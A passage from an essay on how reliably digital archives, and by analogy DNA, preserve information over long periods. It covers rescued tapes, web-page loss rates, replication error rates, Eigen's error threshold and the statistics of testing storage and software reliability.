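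A surviving copy is not much use without a way to read it. The Apollo engineers had a working machine but no tapes, while the Lunar Orbiter team had both only because Evans saved the drives as well as the tapes. Film is easier to read because it needs only a light and a lens, and the Nimbus researchers could use a modern scanner. The BBC Domesday Project, like Lunar Orbiter, depended on a few surviving machines and on people willing to spend months on them.

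Several of these rescues relied on a plan not being followed. Evans kept tapes that others wanted to discard, and PCs in Korean ministries held copies of files that, under the rules, should have been only on G-Drive. A more efficient organisation would have thrown out the tapes, and one with tighter control of its computers would have wiped the temporary files. Letting other people keep copies that an institution does not control might therefore help it survive its own mistakes, though this is awkward if the data is secret.

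### How much disappears without making the news

The best-known broad measurement of digital loss covers the web. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center sampled almost a million pages that the Common Crawl archive had collected between 2013 and 2023. In October 2023, Pew tried to open each page at its original address. It found that 38 percent of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 8 percent of the pages from 2023, which had been collected less than a year earlier.

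Losing 38 percent of web pages in ten years is equivalent to losing 4.7 percent every year, a half-life of about 14.5 years. The true rate is probably not constant. If pages kept disappearing at 8 percent a year, 57 percent would be gone after ten years, so pages that survive their first year or two seem to last longer than new ones.

These figures measure how often pages leave their original address, so they can overstate or understate how much information is lost. A page that had moved counted as missing, and Common Crawl had saved a copy of the pages in the sample. But a page that still opened counted as present, even if its owner had rewritten every word. The sample also excluded pages that no crawler ever found, which are the least likely to have a copy anywhere.

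Individual stories are a much worse guide to the rate of loss, because news reports favour big, sudden events. A fire that stops 709 government systems makes front pages around the world, but nobody reports it when a university department loses a folder of old results, and often nobody in the department knows. The Digital Preservation Coalition's Bit List covers some materials that disappear quietly, such as non-standard public records, which it rates as Practically Extinct, but it doesn't measure how much is lost.

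Successes also go unnoticed, because people rarely write articles about files that open normally after 30 years. Suppose 10,000 archives each run for ten years, 100 of them lose something important, and journalists report 20 of those losses and none of the 9,900 successes. A reader who knows only the 20 stories can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Estimating it requires studies that count survivors as well as losses, as Backblaze does with its drives and Pew did with web pages.

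First reports also tend to make losses look worse than they turn out to be. The destruction of G-Drive was international news in October 2025, and reports often gave the wrong number of people affected. The recovery of five million items appeared months later in a short Korean article about staff bonuses. But other losses go unreported because nobody remembers that the data exists, so nobody tries to rescue it. If Evans had given in, the Lunar Orbiter tapes would not have been rescued, and probably few people would have noticed that they were gone.

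The record is also short, and no one has yet had to rescue a digital collection after everyone who understood it had died. A computer first ran a program from electronic memory in 1948, and even the Nimbus film was less than 50 years old when researchers scanned it. Wingo's team could still find people who knew how the Ampex drives worked, and engineers who had been there in 1969 carried out the Apollo search.

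## Do living genomes show that information can last for billions of years?

Living things have been copying DNA for more than 3.5 billion years. No whole genome has stayed the same for nearly that long, but some genes are still recognisably the same in bacteria, plants and people. These genes seem to be strong evidence that regular copying and repair can preserve some information almost indefinitely, although cells preserve DNA differently from the way an archive preserves files.

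### Three checks when a cell copies its DNA

The two strands of DNA carry the same information, because A pairs with T and C pairs with G. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands, and an enzyme called a DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each. A wrong base usually fits too badly for the polymerase to attach it. If the polymerase does attach one, the misshapen pair slows it down, and the end of the new strand tends to move into another part of the enzyme, which cuts the wrong base off. Biologists call this proofreading. Then, in mismatch repair, other proteins find any remaining mismatched pairs, remove a stretch of the new strand around each one and fill the gap.

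The error rates below follow Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*. The last column is for one division of a human cell, which copies 12.8 billion bases. It assumes one initial error per 100,000 bases, which proofreading reduces a hundredfold and mismatch repair reduces a further thousandfold.

| Step | Error rate after it | Wrong bases left in a human cell |
|---|---|---|
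| Choice of base | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 128,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million | 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion | About 1 |

A mismatch shows that one of two bases is wrong, but not which one. The bacterium *E. coli* attaches chemical tags to its DNA. A new strand has no tags at first, so the repair proteins can distinguish it from the old one. Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate reveals the origin and dynamics*, followed more than 20,000 copying errors in living cells. Many mutations came from errors that the repair proteins had detected but failed to correct, because the difference between the strands doesn't last long. If the wrong base is still there at the next division, the cell copies it accurately, and one of the new cells gets a matching pair that the repair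 proteins can't detect as an error. Similarly, if an archive computes a new checksum from a file that a faulty processor has already changed, the checksum will match the damaged file.

### Repairing damage between divisions

DNA also decays when nothing is copying it. By common estimates, a human cell loses thousands of bases a day to reactions with water. Most of this damage affects only one strand, so enzymes can cut out the damaged part and rebuild it from the other strand.

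The repair is less reliable when the damage looks like normal DNA. A C can turn into U, which doesn't belong in DNA, and enzymes remove it. But a C that carries a chemical tag turns into T instead, a normal DNA base that the cell may keep. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes at tagged Cs are one of two patterns that account for most single-base mutations. It also reports that most mutations seem to start with damage and can arise without cell division. Neurons, which don't divide, gain mutations about ten times as fast as the cells that produce sperm.

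The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can recover from much worse damage. A radiation dose of 5,000 grays, about 1,000 times the dose that typically kills a person, breaks its genome into hundreds of pieces. *Rising from the Ashes* (Cox, Keck and Battista, 2010) reports that the bacterium joins the pieces into complete chromosomes within three to four hours, with no measurable deaths.

It can do this because each cell has several copies of its genome, which break in different places. Suppose one copy of a sentence breaks into "keep one spare" and "copy in another town", and a second breaks into "keep one", "spare copy in" and "another town". The piece "spare copy in" overlaps both pieces of the first copy and shows how they join. In the cell, overlapping pieces act as templates for extending each other, and the finished chromosomes are a patchwork of old and new DNA. At extremely high doses,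 however, the bacterium joins some pieces in the wrong order, according to *Characterization of gross genome rearrangements in Deinococcus radiodurans recA mutants*. It also could not restore a stretch that every copy had lost.

### A human genome after 10,000 years

*Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of new human mutations. The team sequenced 28 members of one family with five different methods and estimated that each child has 98 to 206 mutations not inherited from either parent, with an average of 152. About 75 of these are changes to single bases, and about 65 are insertions or deletions in repetitive stretches of DNA. Earlier studies found only 60 to 70 mutations per child, largely because they often left out the regions that mutate most. These results come from a single family,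 so the average for humanity may be different.

*Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (Baehr and Call, 2026) uses a human generation time of 26.9 years, so 10,000 years is about 372 generations. A person born 10,000 years from now would have about 56,500 accumulated changes at 152 mutations per generation, or about 24,000 at 65 per generation. Selection would remove some of the harmful changes, but the genome would still be far from a perfect copy of today's.

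For comparison, suppose somebody stored the 50-kilobyte charter from the earlier examples in a part of the human genome that doesn't affect survival. At two bits per base, it would take up 200,000 bases. Single-base changes occur about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ times per base per generation, so the charter would have about one wrong base after 10,000 years and about 90 after a million. After a billion years, about a third of its bases would be wrong. Finnveden's five copies with daily votes would do far better if their errors were independent.

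### Genes that hardly change

Some genes have lasted much better than others. DNA winds around proteins called histones. One of these, histone H4, has 102 amino acids (the units that make up a protein), and only two differ between cattle and peas, whose last common ancestor lived more than a billion years ago. Some stretches of the RNA in ribosomes, which build proteins in every cell, are nearly identical in all known life.

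Natural selection keeps these sequences almost constant, because most changes to them kill the organism or leave it with fewer descendants. Even a small disadvantage is enough to make a variant rare if the population is large. A variant whose carriers leave 1 percent fewer descendants than everyone else will fall from half the population to 1 percent in about 460 generations.

But selection preserves what a gene does, and it preserves the exact sequence only where changes would affect that function. Cells read genes in groups of three bases, and several groups can stand for the same amino acid. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine, for example, so a change from one to another leaves the protein unchanged and usually does little harm. The histone H4 genes of cattle and peas therefore differ much more than the proteins do. A hash of their common ancestor's gene would match neither modern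 version.

Selection also doesn't preserve a function that an organism doesn't need. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. The ancestors of humans got plenty from their food, so losing the ability did them little harm, and we still carry a broken copy of the gene. Similarly, safeguard code that is needed only in a rare emergency could stay broken for centuries without causing trouble that would make somebody look at it.

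### How long a sequence selection can maintain

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit on how much information a population can maintain through selection alone. Suppose an original sequence has L bases and reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, and each base has a probability q of being right in the copy. A whole copy is then perfect with probability q^L. The original survives in competition with its mutants only if σ × q^L is greater than 1. When errors are rare, this means that L must be less than about

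ln σ / (1 − q).

This limit is the error threshold. If σ is 10 and 1 percent of bases are wrong in each copy, the threshold is about 230 bases. With 100 bases, 37 percent of copies are perfect, so the original still increases 3.7 times as fast as its mutants. With 300 bases, only 5 percent of copies are perfect, so the original increases half as fast as the mutants and disappears, even though it reproduces faster than every mutant.

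Even a 1 percent error rate is optimistic for the first self-copying molecules, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*. This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires complex enzymes, and those enzymes need long genes, but long genes can't survive without accurate copying.

The formula simplifies by assuming that there is one good sequence and that all its mutants are equally bad. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the threshold's position, and even its existence, depend on how mutations affect reproduction. If half of all changes were harmless, the limit in the example would double to about 460 bases. Harmless changes also help explain how humans can have such a large genome. With σ still at 10, the human mutation rate per generation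 would give a limit of about 190 million bases. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.2 billion bases, but only about 36 million code for proteins. Sexual reproduction also helps, because it can separate a good gene from a harmful mutation elsewhere in the genome.

Archives don't face this limit. Selection can remove a mistake only by eliminating the organism that carries it, along with the rest of its genome. A custodian with a good copy can correct one wrong bit and keep the rest, so a longer file is more work to maintain but not impossible.

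### Why evolution stops improving accuracy

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, since most mutations that have an effect are harmful. The biologist Michael Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis as an answer. As copying becomes more accurate, each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations, until the benefit is too small for selection to act on.

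Suppose a variant of a repair gene causes one extra harmful mutation in every 1,000 children, and each of these mutations reduces the number of descendants its carriers leave by 1 percent. Sexual reproduction soon separates the variant from most of the mutations it caused. As *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains, the variant's disadvantage is therefore roughly the damage it does in one generation, here 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

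Family sizes also vary by chance, and this random drift outweighs selection when the variant's disadvantage is much below about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). If N is 10,000, the threshold is one in 20,000, so the variant can spread by chance. If N is a million, the threshold is one in two million, and selection will usually remove the variant. A variant that prevented the same number of mutations would have an equally small advantage, and could easily die out in the smaller population.

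The hypothesis fits the broad pattern. Single-celled organisms with nuclei have enormous populations, and their mutation rates per generation are up to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates. De Manuel and colleagues are less sure that the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals. A rival explanation is that proofreading and repair take energy and time, and beyond some point greater accuracy doesn't justify using more of either. Baehr and Call object that biologists usually estimate effective population size from the mutation rate. Their model instead uses genome size, body mass, temperature and generation time, and accounts for about 93 percent of the variation among 19 organisms. It doesn't settle the question, because that figure falls to about 75 percent when the model has to predict organisms left out of the fitting, and the variables are closely related to one another.

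If Lynch is right, the human mutation rate shows where selection stopped being effective and is a poor guide to what is physically possible. Bacteria offer some support for this. In experiments described in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, populations without mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that cells have a lot of unused capacity for accuracy. An archive's custodians can choose to make its copying more accurate than evolution would ever make a genome's, so human mutation rates are not evidence against Finnveden's calculation.

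### Changes that help their carriers

The most important difference between a genome and an archive is that life has no master copy to check against.

| Change | Living genomes | An archive with a trusted hash |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | Can spread by chance | Custodian detects and reverses it |
| Harms its carrier | Selection tends to remove it | Custodian detects and reverses it |
| Helps its carrier | Selection tends to spread it | Custodian can detect it, but somebody must want to reverse it |
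| Corrects a fault in the original | Selection tends to spread it | Custodian reverses it, unless somebody approves it as an amendment |

In cancer, a mutation that makes a cell divide faster gives that cell more descendants, even though the growing tumour may kill the person. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, found a similar process in the stem cells that produce sperm. They identified 40 genes in which certain mutations help a stem cell multiply faster than its neighbours. Most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or a higher risk of cancer in children. Among men over 50, 3 to 5 percent of sperm carry a mutation that probably causes disease, and the advantage to stem cells makes such mutations two to three times as common as they would otherwise be. A later study, *Mutation timing, accumulation,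 and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, estimated that the share of sperm with a known mutation of this kind rises from 0.35 percent at age 30 to 2 percent at 60.

These stem cells work well, so nothing in the testis removes them. Selection acts against the mutations later, when children who inherit them have fewer children of their own. Disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm in 31 genes. In the general population, 27 of those genes had fewer such mutations than expected. In the other four, selection between generations had apparently been too weak to remove the mutations.

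Some pieces of DNA, called "selfish" genetic elements, spread by inserting new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, without improving any cell. Porubsky and colleagues found that one had recently done this in the family they studied, adding 3,407 bases about 23 million bases from its probable source.

A corrupted value specification could last for the same reason. Suppose a charter makes leaders step down after eight years, and that clause disappears from the copy that an institution's AI systems consult. The leaders stay in office, but the institution still collects taxes and enforces its laws, and it may even become more stable, so no failure forces anyone to investigate. Comparing the copy with the original would reveal the change immediately, but the leaders may control who makes the comparison, or may declare the new version a valid amendment.

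Competition between institutions would not reliably correct this. It would favour charters that help institutions outlast their rivals, and a charter without term limits might do that better than the original. The lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could also involve a single dominant institution, which would have no rivals to replace it if its values became corrupted.

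## Can anyone verify that an archive will last a century?

The oldest digital archives are only decades old, so anyone who claims that an archive will last for centuries has to rely on tests and calculations. David Rosenthal proposed judging such claims by whether the archive could keep a petabyte for a century with a 50 percent chance that every bit survives. He considered this a low bar, because scientific collections of that size already existed and their owners wanted to keep them for much longer.

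### A petabyte for a century

Rosenthal first simplified the problem by ignoring every cause of loss except random bit rot. Each bit then behaves like a radioactive atom, with the same small chance of changing every year. If that chance is r, the probability that all N bits survive for t years is e^(−rNt). For this to be 50 percent, rNt must equal ln 2. The bit half-life is (ln 2)/r, so

required bit half-life = N × t.

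A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so keeping it for 100 years requires a bit half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 57 million times the age of the universe. *Keeping Bits Safe* uses CERN's tests to calculate a half-life of at most 200 million years for data in a single storage system, about four billion times too short.

Moving the data to new machines every five years doesn't lower the requirement. Rosenthal points out that the same number of bits is still at risk for the same number of years, and each move can add errors.

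### Waiting for a bit to flip

Nobody can watch a bit for 10¹⁷ years, but a tester can watch a great many bits for one year. Rosenthal imagined filling 1,000 one-petabyte systems, a total of one exabyte, and checking all the data a year later. If the systems were only just good enough, the expected number of flipped bits would be

8 × 10¹⁸ × (ln 2) / (8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 7.

*Keeping Bits Safe* gives five, probably because Rosenthal spread the 50 percent risk evenly over 100 years. Either number is small enough for chance to affect the result a lot, so he concluded that the tester would need much more data or much more time.

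A tester who sees no flips can use the "rule of three". If something never happens in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident its true rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke is probably below one in 1,000. The rule works because when we expect three events, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent.

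A storage system that only just met Rosenthal's target would average 0.69 flips per 100 petabyte-years (a petabyte-year is one petabyte stored for one year), or three flips in about 430 petabyte-years. If bits fail independently, a test of that size without a flip would support the target at 95 percent confidence. The test would take just over five months with an exabyte of data. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that the same reasoning works at other confidence levels. For 99 percent confidence, the test must be large enough to expect 4.6 flips instead of three, which takes about 660 petabyte-years.

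A good system could still fail this test. To have a 90 percent chance of passing at the 95 percent level, it would have to be about 28 times better than the target. If one bit flipped, the tester could reach the same confidence by continuing to about 680 petabyte-years, but only if the plan had allowed for one flip from the start.

In 2010 Rosenthal thought the experiment was too expensive. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center's prices, storing an exabyte on disk for a year would have cost about a billion dollars. Backblaze's 45,665 Western Digital drives in the earlier table can hold about an exabyte in total, so a large storage company could now run the test on data it already holds. Rosenthal also warned that the comparisons would have to be almost free of errors. A tester could remove most false alarms by rereading any file that seemed damaged.

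### Losing many bits at once

Rosenthal mainly argues that real losses are correlated and that no affordable test covers all their causes. The test above measures only random bit rot, but according to Rosenthal, operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego centre over 20 years.

Suppose a petabyte is stored in a building where the only danger is a fire that destroys everything, on average once in 1,000 years. The data has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, far better than Rosenthal's target. Yet each bit has a half-life of only 693 years, which is hopelessly short by the formula. A year's test of an exabyte in the same building would almost certainly find no damage, but it would reveal hardly anything about the risk of fire.

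In *Beating Bit-Rot*, a set of notes for an article, Jackson calls the half-life model misleading because it treats bits as uncorrelated. Replacing an array's disks with the same number of smaller ones would reduce how much data it holds but might not change its chance of losing some. Jackson adds that the real uncertainty comes from events such as disasters, which have almost nothing to do with errors in single bits.

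Rosenthal accepts that bits fail together but still calls a long enough half-life necessary, though not sufficient. The fire example shows that such a half-life isn't necessary if bits lost in a fire count as changed. Jackson is right about the model, but his objection doesn't make an archive easier to verify, since disasters are harder to test for than flipped bits. In a later notebook, Jackson says he used to think bit storage was essentially solved and has since realised it is harder than he thought.

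To measure the risk of losing everything at once, a tester has to count archives instead of bits. If 430 archive-years pass without a total loss, we can be 95 percent confident that an archive has at least a 50 percent chance of lasting a century, however much data it holds. Forty-three archives could provide this evidence in ten years, but only if they faced separate hazards and resembled the archive in question. For an event that would destroy every archive on Earth, the same evidence would take 430 years because we have only one Earth to observe.

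### What an average lifetime leaves out

Storage companies have usually described reliability as a mean time to data loss. Sun Microsystems claimed 2.4 million years for one of its products, but its terms of sale disclaimed liability for any loss. *Keeping Bits Safe* shows that such an average can hide a high risk of early loss. If three of ten systems lose data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the average is still about 2.4 million years, but a buyer has a 30 percent chance of losing data in the first year.

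No company has observed its products for millions of years, so these averages come from models. *Mean time to meaningless* (Greenan, Plank and Wylie, 2010) criticises the usual model for ignoring ageing, as the makers' figures for new drives also do, and for ignoring how much of a repair is complete. If a disk array can survive two failures and the first failed disk is 90 percent rebuilt when the second fails, an unreadable sector elsewhere threatens only the last 10 percent. The model counts any such sector as a loss, so it can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

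The average can still be useful for rough comparisons. Amer and co-authors compared it with exact solutions of the same kind of model for five arrangements of disks. The average was generally a good guide to long-term reliability, except for arrays that nobody repairs. It significantly underestimated short-term reliability, partly because a new array starts with every disk working.

Greenan and colleagues propose measuring a system's expected data loss over a stated period, divided by its usable capacity. A program draws random failure and repair times for every disk, using distributions that match real drives. It simulates the system over a period such as ten years, records the bytes lost, and averages the results of many runs. The researchers compared this measure with four others for an array of eight one-terabyte disks, one of which holds parity.

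| Measure | Result | Main weakness, according to Greenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to data loss | 37.6 years | Doesn't give the risk during the system's working life |
| Bit half-life | 26.1 years | Same |
| Double-disk failures per 1,000 arrays | 183 | Applies only to certain kinds of array |
| Losses per petabyte-year | 3.32 | Doesn't show how much data each loss destroys |
| Expected loss in ten years | 14.41 bytes per usable terabyte | None listed |

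They calculated their half-life for the whole array, whereas Rosenthal defined his for a single bit. Theirs is the mean time to data loss multiplied by ln 2. Converting the expected loss to a half-life for each bit gives about 480 billion years, which is still 1.7 million times too short for the petabyte.

The new measure also has a weakness, because an expected loss can depend almost entirely on disasters so rare that a simulation never produces one. The array has seven usable terabytes, so it should lose about 101 bytes in ten years on average. With 183 losses per 1,000 arrays, each loss would destroy about 550 bytes, roughly one disk sector. But if one array in a million lost a full terabyte, that alone would add about 143,000 bytes per usable terabyte to the average. The published result therefore appears to include only small losses.

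For safeguard code, the chance of losing anything matters more than the average amount, and the simulation can report that chance too.

### A megabyte for 10,000 years

Rosenthal's standard is hard to meet mostly because a petabyte is so large. The table applies the same formula to smaller files, again with a 50 percent chance that every bit survives. The last column shows how much testing with no bit flips would give 95 percent confidence.

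| What to keep | Required bit half-life | Test without a flip |
|---|---|---|
| One petabyte for 100 years | 8 × 10¹⁷ years | 430 petabyte-years |
| A two-terabyte AI model for 10,000 years | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ years | 86 petabyte-years |
| One megabyte for 10,000 years | 8 × 10¹⁰ years | 43 gigabyte-years |
| The 50-kilobyte charter for 10,000 years | 4 × 10⁹ years | 2.2 gigabyte-years |

The megabyte's requirement is ten million times easier to meet than the petabyte's, even though the megabyte has to last 100 times as long. To support a 50 percent chance of survival, a tester could fill a one-terabyte drive with known data and check it after 16 days. Supporting a 99 percent chance would take about three terabyte-years of testing, or three such drives for a year.

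A single copy on storage as unreliable as CERN's would miss the megabyte's target by a factor of at least 400. If each bit had a half-life of 200 million years and errors were independent, three copies compared once a year would meet the target, with about a three-in-a-million chance of losing a bit in 10,000 years.

A 16-day test measures only today's hardware. It can't show how a drive will behave after ten years, or how drives not yet designed will behave. Accelerated ageing can help test for slow decay in a medium, but the custodian still has to test each new generation of hardware. This takes little effort for a small file, so a custodian can easily test for random decay.

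Nobody has verified that an archive can survive a deliberate attack or a failure that affects every copy, or that distant future readers will understand it. A software bug could erase all three copies of the megabyte as easily as all copies of a petabyte. Ten years without a successful attack are only weak evidence about the next ten, because attackers learn new methods. Nobody can test whether readers in the year 12,000 will understand the file.

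### The limits of testing software

Safety engineers met the same obstacle when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted some flight systems to have no more than about a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system with that chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

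Testing takes less time if a program acts rarely and a computer can simulate its decisions quickly. If the program makes one decision a month and each takes a tenth of a second to simulate, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test of only 16 days. Safeguard code that seldom has to act might therefore be much easier to test than flight controls.

But the simulation has to be realistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. In the earlier temperature example, the program would have passed tests with a simulator that reported tenths of a degree, and the tests would not have revealed the mismatch with the new sensor.

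A good record provides less assurance than people tend to think. In an earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for T years without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t years is

T / (T + t).

An archive that has lost nothing in 25 years therefore has a 50 percent chance of another 25 years without loss, a 20 percent chance of another 100 and a 0.25 percent chance of another 10,000. Justifying better odds requires knowing how the archive works as well as its record.

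A similar formula estimates how reliable a method is. If a method has worked every one of the n times it was tried, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful moves to new hardware, the next move has a 92 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that the next 20 moves, about a century's worth, all succeed is 35 percent.

Some software faults are also extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Someone would probably replace a program on a single machine before such a fault appeared, but if 1,000 machines ran the program, the fault would appear about every five years.

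Engineers can often avoid testing a whole system by testing its parts and calculating the rest. Finnveden's estimate for preserving a petabyte for a billion years uses this method. At the error rate he assumed, a terabyte would have about 120 flipped bits a day, so anyone could measure the rate quickly. But the calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently.

Butler and Finelli show why testing can't establish that independence. If two versions of a program each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, the risk would be 1,000 times higher, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that programs fail together too often, but no feasible experiment can show that they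 do so rarely enough. Archives that store copies at several sites face the same problem, because their data will last only if the fraction of losses shared between sites is tiny.

Mathematical proof can help with software, but it has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini stand by their original conclusion but deny setting one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

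### Checks that custodians can make

An audit can establish the condition of an archive today. If a custodian checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds no damage, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the files are damaged. A sample that small would almost certainly miss a single damaged file among a million, so the custodian of a charter or safeguard code should check every file.

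Auditing a copy that someone else holds takes more care. *Keeping Bits Safe* describes an Amazon storage service that lets a customer send a hash along with a file. A faulty or dishonest service could later return that hash without having kept the file. Rosenthal recommends asking the service to hash the file together with a new random number, as LOCKSS polls do.

A restoration drill tests both whether the bits are intact and whether people can use the archive. Secure copies were not enough for the British Library in 2023, because it had no working systems to restore them on. In a demanding drill, people who have never worked on the archive have to rebuild the system on new hardware and run the code, using only the stored files and instructions. Thirty successes in a row would give 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure is below about 10 percent. At one drill a year, that would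 take 30 years, by which time the staff and equipment would have changed.

Custodians can test their audits by planting errors in spare copies without telling the auditors. If the auditors find 90 of 100 planted errors, they are probably finding about 90 percent of the real ones. If they also find 45 real errors, there were probably about 50, so about five remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Flipped bits are easy to plant, but an altered rule with a valid signature and a new checksum would be a much better test of whether the archive can detect an attack.

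Independent certification can cover what checksums can't measure. ISO 16363, a standard for auditing digital archives, covers finances, staffing and plans for what happens if the organisation closes, as well as technology. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that following good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable result, and that engineers have collected little evidence of how well their practices work. Certifiers could provide such evidence by publishing how many of the archives they approved later lost data.

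Custodians could use those records to publish an upper limit on the risk of total loss over the next decade, and recalculate it every ten years. If 300 similar, independent archives ran for ten years without a total loss, we could be 95 percent confident that an archive's risk was below 1 percent per decade. An archive with a 1 percent risk per decade would have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A 50 percent chance would require a risk below 0.07 percent per decade, and demonstrating that in ten years with the same confidence would take about 4,300 archives with no total losses.
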